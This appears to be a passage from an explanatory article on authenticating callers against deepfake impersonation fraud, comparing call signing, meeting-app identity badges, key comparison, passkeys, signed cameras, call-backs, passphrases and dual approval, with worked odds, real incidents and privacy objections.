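Suppose the employee's company requires a gesture challenge whenever a caller asks for money to be sent to a new account. The app prompts the fake officer to turn his head and then cover one eye. Under the assumptions above, about 1% of such requests are fraudulent. If the challenge performs as it did for Firc and colleagues, it catches the impostor 97% of the time, and a failure raises the probability of fraud to about 8%. That is a good reason to call the officer back, but not to accuse him, because most callers who fail are honest.

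If the caller passes, the odds of fraud fall to about 1 in 3,200, and she may feel safe enough to pay. But that figure holds only if an impostor's software is no better than the two tools in the experiment. If his software could pass half the time, a pass would lower the odds only to about 1 in 180. An impostor could also say that his camera has frozen and continue by voice, and she should treat that as a failed challenge.

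## Authenticating the caller, the device and the request

The employee in the example call needs to know whether the call comes from her chief financial officer and whether the company should make the payment, not whether the face on her screen is real. A face-swapping program does not give an impostor the officer's account, his phone or the keys stored on his laptop, so a check on any of these works no matter how good the fake is. Such a check also accepts the real officer when he speaks through a synthetic voice.

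### What there is to authenticate

People use "verified caller" for several different things:

| What the check covers | How it works | What a successful check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A telephone number | The caller's carrier signs the call | Who is holding the phone |
| An account | The caller signs in to the meeting service | Whether someone has stolen the account |
| A cryptographic key | The caller's device signs a random challenge | Whose key it is and who is using the device |
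| A legal person, meaning a named human or company | The caller presents a signed identity credential | Whether that person may ask for the money |
| A physical camera | The camera's hardware signs the picture | What was in front of the lens |
| A particular request | Someone approves one amount to one payee | Whether the approver has been deceived |

An endpoint is the account, app or device at one end of a call. It is authenticated if it proves its identity cryptographically. This check doesn't cover the picture or sound, so an authenticated endpoint can still send a synthetic face. Video from an unauthenticated endpoint may also be real.

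### Signed telephone calls

Callers can make a false number appear on the recipient's phone, which the industry calls spoofing. Some of it is lawful, as when a business displays its main number on all outgoing calls. To expose the rest, US carriers use a system called STIR/SHAKEN, in which the caller's carrier vouches for the number. The industry set up the SHAKEN framework and a body to govern it in 2018, according to that body's annual report (STI-GA (2026)). The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the US telecommunications regulator, describes how a signed call works:

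1. The caller's carrier decides how much it knows about its customer and the customer's right to use the number.
2. It puts the number, its own name and an attestation level of A, B or C into a small signed record called a PASSporT.
3. The record travels with the message that sets up the call, along with the location of the carrier's public key.
4. The recipient's carrier checks the signature and can use the result when it decides whether to block or label the call.

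A carrier can give a call level A if it put the call onto the internet-based phone network itself, can identify the customer, and has verified that the customer may use the number. Level B means the carrier knows the customer but hasn't verified their right to use the number. Level C covers calls from people the carrier has no relationship with, such as those arriving through an international gateway. If the chief financial officer rings a New York office from London, his legitimate call may well arrive at level C.

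None of the levels covers the voice. A thief who picks up the officer's unlocked phone gets the same level A as the officer.

Coverage is still poor. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), which draws on calls received by hundreds of carriers that use the company's software, reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has recorded. Only 33.8% arrived with level A attestation, up from 30.1% in December 2025.

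Many signatures are lost on the way because STIR/SHAKEN works only on internet-based networks, and older switching equipment along a call's route removes them. *Non-IP Networks and STIR/SHAKEN*, from the Cloud Communications Alliance, describes this as a leading cause of unsigned calls. The FCC has proposed giving operators of such equipment two years to upgrade it or adopt another method of authentication. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from December 2025*, TransNexus suspects that some carriers deliberately choose old routes to hide that they signed a call.

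Signatures that do arrive can be wrong. The FCC found that one carrier, Lingo Telecom, had given level A to 3,978 spoofed calls carrying a deepfaked message in the voice of then-President Joe Biden. It also cites an analysis by the American Bankers Association and others of 12,900 calls that illegally spoofed the numbers of 47 banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had level A or B. As of May 2026, the governing body had never on its own initiative permanently withdrawn a carrier's authorisation to sign calls, except over unpaid fees or missing revenue data.

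Fraudsters can also avoid spoofing numbers. In SIM-box fraud, they load a device with many SIM cards and send calls through ordinary mobile subscriptions, so the numbers are genuine. Transaction Network Services, which analyses call traffic, cites this as one reason carriers can rely less on level A (TNS).

In TransNexus' August data, robocalls made up 3.2% of all calls and 1.6% of calls with level A, so the odds that a call was a robocall were about half as high if it had level A. The absence of level A is no more informative, because if 33.8% of honest calls have it and no fraudulent ones do, its absence multiplies the odds of fraud by 1 / (1 − 0.338), or about 1.5. The system covers only telephone calls, so in a video meeting it could help only with participants who dial in.

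### Names in a meeting window

In many online meetings, participants can type any name they like. Webex, Cisco's meeting service, warns of this in its help pages for encrypted meetings. The participant list in those meetings separates people whose identity an outside authority has verified, those Webex has verified, and those nobody has verified.

Verification usually relies on company sign-in. The officer's app sends him to his employer's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts. He signs in there, and the provider gives the meeting service a signed statement containing his email address. Zoom offers this for encrypted meetings through the identity company Okta. A blue shield appears beside the participant's name, and hovering over it shows his company's domain and verified email address.

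Microsoft has added several such labels to Teams. In a notice to administrators, it announced badges for people from outside the organisation, guests and anonymous participants, due for general release by early March 2026 (Microsoft, 2025). Organisers with a premium licence can require outsiders to enter a code sent to their email address, and Teams then labels them "Email verified". Microsoft's *One-time email passcodes for external presenters in Teams events* (2026) describes a similar check for speakers at online events.

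An email code proves only that the participant can read a particular mailbox. An impostor can register a domain that differs from the company's by one letter, set up a mailbox in the officer's name and pass the check without breaking into a real account. The "external" badge is harder to avoid because it depends on the company's own list of accounts.

That badge could be more useful to the employee than any of the marks on the picture. Suppose the real officer signs in for 98% of his calls and an impostor never can. By the formula used earlier for missing credentials, a missing sign-in then multiplies the odds of fraud by 50. The impostor can't change this by controlling his own computer, because the company's server checks the sign-in. But the employee has to notice a small badge beside a familiar face. The company can remove that need by admitting only signed-in staff to meetings about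 payments.

Zoom's newest option checks that a participant is human, but not that he is an employee. Zoom (2026) announced in April that it would integrate World ID, an identity system from the company Tools for Humanity. A device called the Orb first photographs the user and scans his irises, according to Biometric Update. When he joins a meeting, an app on his phone compares three pictures: a frame from the live video, the Orb's image and a new selfie. If they match, a "Verified Human" badge appears on his video. Participants can also request another check during the call. Zoom invited organisations to join a beta test and planned to release the app later in 2026.

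The three-way match should catch a face swap, because the officer's face in the video would not match the face the impostor enrolled. However, the impostor could pass the check with his own face and then start the swap, so the employee would need to request a second check when he asks for money. The badge doesn't show her the caller's name, because Zoom passes no personal data to other participants. The announcement also doesn't mention any check on the voice.

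### Encryption keys and the people who hold them

End-to-end encryption keeps eavesdroppers out of a call but does not by itself establish who is on the line. In a common method, the employee's app picks a secret number *a* and sends *g*^*a*, where *g* is a public value and the arithmetic makes it infeasible to recover *a*. The caller's app picks *b* and sends *g*^*b*. Both apps can then compute *g*^(*ab*), which becomes the basis of the encryption, but an eavesdropper who has seen both messages cannot.

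An attacker who can replace those messages, rather than only read them, can agree on one secret with the employee and another with the officer, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passes between them. Webex argues in a white paper that most services claiming end-to-end security protect only against eavesdroppers, not against a meeting provider that poses as a participant.

Users can detect a man in the middle by comparing keys. Both apps calculate a short code from the values they exchanged, and the codes differ if somebody replaced those values. The messaging app Signal shows each pair of users a 60-digit "safety number". Webex's *Deploy Zero-Trust Meetings* describes a code shared by everyone in a meeting. ZRTP, a protocol for encrypted calls published in 2011, can use a code of only four characters from a set of 32. There are 32⁴ = 1,048,576 such codes, so an attacker has about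 a one-in-a-million chance of a match. The attacker cannot try many values until one fits, because the protocol makes one side commit to its value before the other side reveals its own.

Participants often compare these codes by reading them aloud, which assumes they can recognise each other's voices. Maliheh Shirvanian and Nitesh Saxena showed in 2014 that an attacker could imitate a speaker well enough to fake a short code. Voice conversion makes this much easier, so people should now compare codes in person or through another channel.

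On the example call, the codes would match because nobody is intercepting the connection between the employee and the impostor, and the encryption works. A key identifies the officer only if the employee received it from him earlier or if someone she trusts has certified it. Webex uses the second method in its encrypted meetings, where each participant's app presents a certificate and the other apps check it with the authority that issued it.

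Once the employee has a colleague's correct key, her app can warn her when it changes. But the key can also change when the colleague gets a new phone. If 200 colleagues each replace their phones every three years, she will see more than one warning a week, and nearly all of them will be harmless.

### Passkeys and identity wallets

Stolen passwords would undermine everything that depends on company sign-in, and passkeys are much harder to steal. When the officer registers, his laptop or phone creates a key pair for that one website and keeps the private key. To sign in, he unlocks the device with a fingerprint or PIN, and it signs a random challenge from the site together with the site's address. A signature collected by an imitation site contains the wrong address, so a thief can't use it on the real site. Texted codes lack this protection because the real site accepts a code from whoever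 enters it first.

Passkeys are already common. In May 2025, Microsoft reported that its users were registering nearly a million a day. A passkey authenticates an account at sign-in, which may be hours before a call, so a meeting app could ask for a fresh signature when somebody requests a payment. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* similarly proposes that companies treat a sensitive spoken request like a login and have the person approve a phone notification or quote a one-time code. It acknowledges that attackers can get around these checks, for example by sending notifications until a tired user taps "approve".

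A digital identity wallet holds credentials about a legal person. Under a 2024 regulation, every EU country is due to offer its residents one by the end of 2026. The government, or another issuer, signs a list of facts such as name and date of birth. So that the holder can reveal one fact without the others, the issuer does not sign the facts directly but a hash of each one:

hᵢ = H(saltᵢ, labelᵢ, valueᵢ)

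The salt is a random number that prevents outsiders from guessing a value and checking the guess against its hash. To prove his name, the officer sends only the name and its salt. The employee's app recomputes the hash from them and finds it in the signed list, without receiving any information about his date of birth. The wallet also signs a fresh challenge with its own key, so a copied credential is useless without the phone.

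For a call, the challenge would have to name the meeting. Otherwise an impostor could lure the real officer to another website, ask him to prove his name there, and pass his answer to the employee. No major meeting app appears to show wallet credentials to participants yet. Even when one does, a government wallet will prove the caller's name, but his employer would have to issue a second credential to show that he is its chief financial officer.

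### Cameras that sign their pictures

Sign-in and keys do not show whether the officer himself is in front of the camera. A secure camera would solve part of this problem. It would have a certificate from the manufacturer and a private key stored in a chip that the computer's software cannot reach. During a call, the employee's app would send the camera a fresh random number. The camera would hash each stretch of video together with that number and sign the result, and her app would check the signature.

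A virtual camera has no certified key, so it could not sign the swapped face. It could not reuse the real camera's signature either, because the swap changes the picture. The random number would prevent it from replaying signed video from an earlier call.

Compression and background blur both break a signature, so a protected part of the computer would have to apply them to the signed picture and then sign the result together with a statement about the software that made the changes. Such a statement from hardware is called an attestation.

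No maker appears to sell a complete protected camera path for calls, but parts of one exist. Apple and Google let a service check that it is communicating with its own unmodified app on a genuine phone, which makes it harder to insert a virtual camera but doesn't authenticate the picture. Some Windows laptops protect the path from the built-in camera to the face recognition that unlocks the computer, but ordinary calling apps don't use that path. Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk showed the need for such protection in 2021, when he unlocked a Windows computer with a USB device that posed as a camera and sent a stored infrared picture of the owner.

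Signing is further along for photographs. Leica released a camera that attaches C2PA records in 2023. In 2025, Google's Pixel 10 phone began doing the same, and Sony extended signing to recorded video on some cameras. All of these devices sign finished files. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* notes that a record may describe a photograph as "Digital capture sampled from real life". A photograph of a monitor could carry the same description.

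Implementation mistakes can also make a camera's signatures unreliable. In September 2025, Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked its certificates after a photographer found that one camera's multiple-exposure mode could put a valid signature on a picture from another source.

A secure camera pointed at a screen showing the swapped face would still produce a valid signature, because it did record that scene. Sony tries to detect this in photographs by also recording depth, since a screen is flat. A depth sensor on a laptop could do the same for calls, but it would not detect a mask or a lifelike robotic face, which have real depth. A secure microphone has the same weakness, because the impostor can play the converted voice through a loudspeaker.

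A signed capture path would make impersonation harder and stop the simplest attack, in which the impostor selects a virtual camera from a menu. It would also reject honest callers with old webcams for many years.

### Checks outside the call

Three procedures work even if the face and voice are perfect and the employee is convinced. She can call the officer back, ask for something only he knows, or use a payment system that requires another person's approval.

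A call-back must go to a number the employee already had or one from the company directory, never to one from the invitation or the meeting chat. The call-back works because spoofing changes only the number displayed on an incoming call. When the employee dials, the network connects her to whoever holds that number. To intercept the call, the impostor would have to divert the officer's line, for instance by persuading the carrier to move the officer's number to a new SIM card. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* recommends this kind of check because an attacker must then compromise two channels at once.

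The impostor will have an excuse ready, such as a broken phone, a plane he is about to board, or a deal too secret to discuss on an office line. A company can make these excuses irrelevant with a rule that no one pays a new account until the call-back succeeds, whoever is asking.

A shared passphrase can authenticate a caller without a second phone. The person who receives the request must ask for the phrase and must not say any of it first. Otherwise, an impostor could get it from one person and use it on another. The phrase should not be a pet's name or anything else that appears online, and people should replace it after use because someone else may have been listening. Since a wrong answer ends the attempt, an impostor has only a 0.05% chance of guessing even a single word chosen at random from a list of 2,000.

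**Dual approval** moves the decision into the payment system, where one employee enters the transfer and a second must release it. It helps more when the second person checks the request independently. If each would approve a fraudulent request 30% of the time and they judge independently, both approve 9% of the time, but the figure stays at 30% if the second always trusts the first. In the Arup case, fake colleagues in a meeting backed up the request, so a second approver who had attended that meeting would have added little protection.

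Banks can tie an approval to one request. EU payment rules have required this for most online payments since 2019. The approval code must depend on the amount and the payee, so changing either invalidates it. This stops a thief from altering a payment after approval, but not from persuading an employee to approve a fraudulent one. The company would gain more by sending the approval request to the registered phone of the officer the caller claims to be. The payment system would then alert the real officer, who could refuse the request while the impostor was still on the line.

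Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer. A mismatch would be a useful warning, but a careful fraudster can avoid one by opening an account for a shell company and giving the employee that company's name.

### Attacks that these checks stopped

The best-known success was at Ferrari. Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that an executive there had received messages, and then a phone call, from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The caller imitated Vigna's southern Italian accent and discussed a confidential acquisition. The executive improvised a passphrase by asking for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

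In April 2024, LastPass, which makes a password manager, described a failed attempt to impersonate its chief executive. An employee received calls, texts and a voicemail over WhatsApp, including audio that faked the chief executive's voice. He ignored them because the company did not do business over WhatsApp and the messages pressed him to hurry, and he reported them to the security team.

The Arup employee discovered the fraud when he checked with head office after transferring the money. A call-back a few hours earlier might have prevented the US$25 million loss.

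These are anecdotes, and companies have more reason to publicise an attack that failed than one that succeeded. Nobody appears to have measured how often call-backs or passphrases stop live impersonation. In a fair test, consenting companies would stage fake calls to staff who follow different rules and count the resulting payments. For now, the main argument for these procedures is their design, since better synthetic video does not help an impostor answer somebody else's phone.

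### The example call and four harder ones

In the example call, the ordinary tools are enough if the company uses them. The impostor has not broken into the company's systems, so he joins the meeting as an outsider and the app can label him as one. If the employee overlooks the label, the call-back reaches the real officer. If she skips the call-back, the second approver still has a chance to call the officer back. The impostor can't get past any of these safeguards by changing the software on his own computer.

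First contact with a stranger is harder to authenticate because the employee has no saved number, earlier key or shared memory to check against. A new supplier's bookkeeper may be genuine and still look like an anonymous guest. The employee can find the supplier's number in a contract or public register and ring its switchboard, or ask a mutual contact to introduce them. Microsoft's *Brand impersonation protection for Teams Calling* (2026) describes a feature that can warn of a narrower danger, first-time outside callers who pose as trusted organisations. An identity wallet would help an employer who interviews a job applicant by video and needs to check the applicant's legal name. It would be less useful with the bookkeeper, whose name the employee wouldn't recognise.

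The participant label fails when an account is stolen, as in the FaceStealer scheme. Passkeys prevent most theft through imitation sites, but malware on the officer's laptop can use his session once he has signed in. The app will then show the thief as verified, which makes the fraud more convincing. A call-back to a separate phone or an approval on a device the malware has not reached still works, but a message to the same account does not, because the thief will answer it.

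The help desk is the weakest point in many companies, since its job is to restore access for people who cannot authenticate. An impostor with the officer's voice might call to say that he has lost his phone and needs a new passkey before a board meeting. If the agent agrees, the impostor gains access to a genuine account and will pass every later check. He may not even need a fake voice. In a 2025 lawsuit, the bleach maker Clorox alleged that help-desk staff at its contractor Cognizant had given an attacker passwords without checking who he was. Cognizant denied blame.

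A safer help desk would never reset an officer's access based on a voice or face. It could ring the number in the staff directory and, if the phone is lost, ask the officer's manager or a colleague who can see him to confirm the request. It could also notify all his existing devices and block the restored account from approving payments for a day. These steps would inconvenience an honest officer who has lost his phone, but a day without payment powers would do much less harm than letting a thief approve payments.

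Calls that appear to come from a relative in distress are the hardest to authenticate. A mother answers a call from an unfamiliar number and hears what sounds like her daughter crying. The caller says she has had an accident, has borrowed a stranger's phone and needs money at once. STIR/SHAKEN may correctly show level A, because the phone's owner is entitled to use the number. The mother has no account or key to check, and her call to her daughter's own phone goes unanswered, as it would if the story were true.

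A family passphrase suits this call best, and the FBI has recommended one since December 2024. But a daughter who has really had an accident may not remember it. The mother should then ask about something only the two of them know, ring other relatives, and find out which hospital or police station is involved and call it herself. She can send help immediately without sending money. This is the only case here in which wrongly rejecting a real caller could be dangerous, so a family should treat a forgotten passphrase as a reason to check further, not as proof of fraud.

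### Objections to identifying callers

The strongest privacy objections are to rules that would make everyone identify themselves. The US is still debating one such rule, an FCC proposal opened for comment in April 2026 that would have carriers collect a name, physical address, government ID number and alternative phone number from each new or renewing customer. CDT and EPIC's *Advancing Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2026), a submission from two American privacy groups, argues that this would end anonymous phone service. A woman fleeing a violent partner would have to create a record that leads to her new address, and a whistleblower would have to register his second phone in his own name.

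Carriers have also failed to protect the data they hold. CDT and EPIC cite a 2021 breach at T-Mobile that exposed the Social Security and driving licence numbers of about 77 million people. The proposal would have carriers keep records for four years after a customer leaves.

The FCC replies, in a passage quoted by the digital-rights group EFF, that verified records would help police identify callers who use the network for crime. The records would be useful after a fraud but would do less to prevent one, because professional fraudsters can supply false documents or call from abroad. Sydney Saubestre of CDT told Fortune (2026) that the plan would "do little to stop the sophisticated scam operations it claims to target".

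Critics of the ID rule do not necessarily oppose authentication. EFF wants the FCC to pursue full adoption of STIR/SHAKEN instead, since a carrier can vouch that a number is genuine without telling the recipient who owns it. Level A attestation still requires that the carrier can identify its customer, but the recipient doesn't need to know who that customer is. A company can also check its own officer's sign-in without a national register of phone users.

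Signing cameras create a similar risk if each has a unique key, because anyone who collects signatures could link a person's calls. Security keys for websites avoid this by using shared attestation keys. Industry rules require at least 100,000 devices to share the same one, so the signature identifies a model rather than its owner. But if someone extracts the shared key, the maker has to revoke it for all of those devices.

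Identity checks can also exclude people, and that objection is harder to answer. According to CDT and EPIC, nearly 29 million voting-age US citizens have no valid driving licence, and more than seven million have no current government photo ID. The requirement to provide an alternative number would also exclude someone buying her first phone. The groups suggest limiting identity checks to high-volume or high-risk customers, which seems right because a person who makes a few calls a day is unlikely to be a source of robocalls. A company can similarly authenticate requests for money and access but let anyone join an ordinary meeting. An employee who can't use a fingerprint reader or a smartphone can still answer a call-back.

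Any scheme with certificates gives somebody the power to issue and withdraw them. An identity provider can lock out a whole company by mistake, and a dishonest insider there could create a false identity for the chief financial officer. World, the project behind Zoom's "Verified Human" badge, concentrates that power further by requiring people to enrol through its own iris scanner. The Next Web's *Zoom partners with Sam Altman’s World* (2026) reports continuing regulatory action against World in Spain, Germany, the Philippines and elsewhere. Zoom says that the matching happens on the user's phone and that the user keeps the data. This reduces the danger of a leak from Zoom but leaves one company in charge of enrolment. Companies that dislike this can compare keys or use a passphrase, neither of which needs a central authority.

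For payments, cost is the easiest objection to answer. The company in the earlier calculations receives 10,000 calls a day, including about ten honest requests to pay a new account, and meets one impostor every ten days. If it calls back every time and each call takes five minutes, it will make 101 call-backs in ten days and spend about eight and a half hours of staff time per impostor. Even if impostors were a hundred times rarer, it would spend about 840 hours per attempt, and that time is worth far less than the US$25 million that Arup lost. For a company whose largest transfer is a few thousand dollars, the staff time could be worth more than the loss it prevents, so it may prefer to call back only above a set amount.
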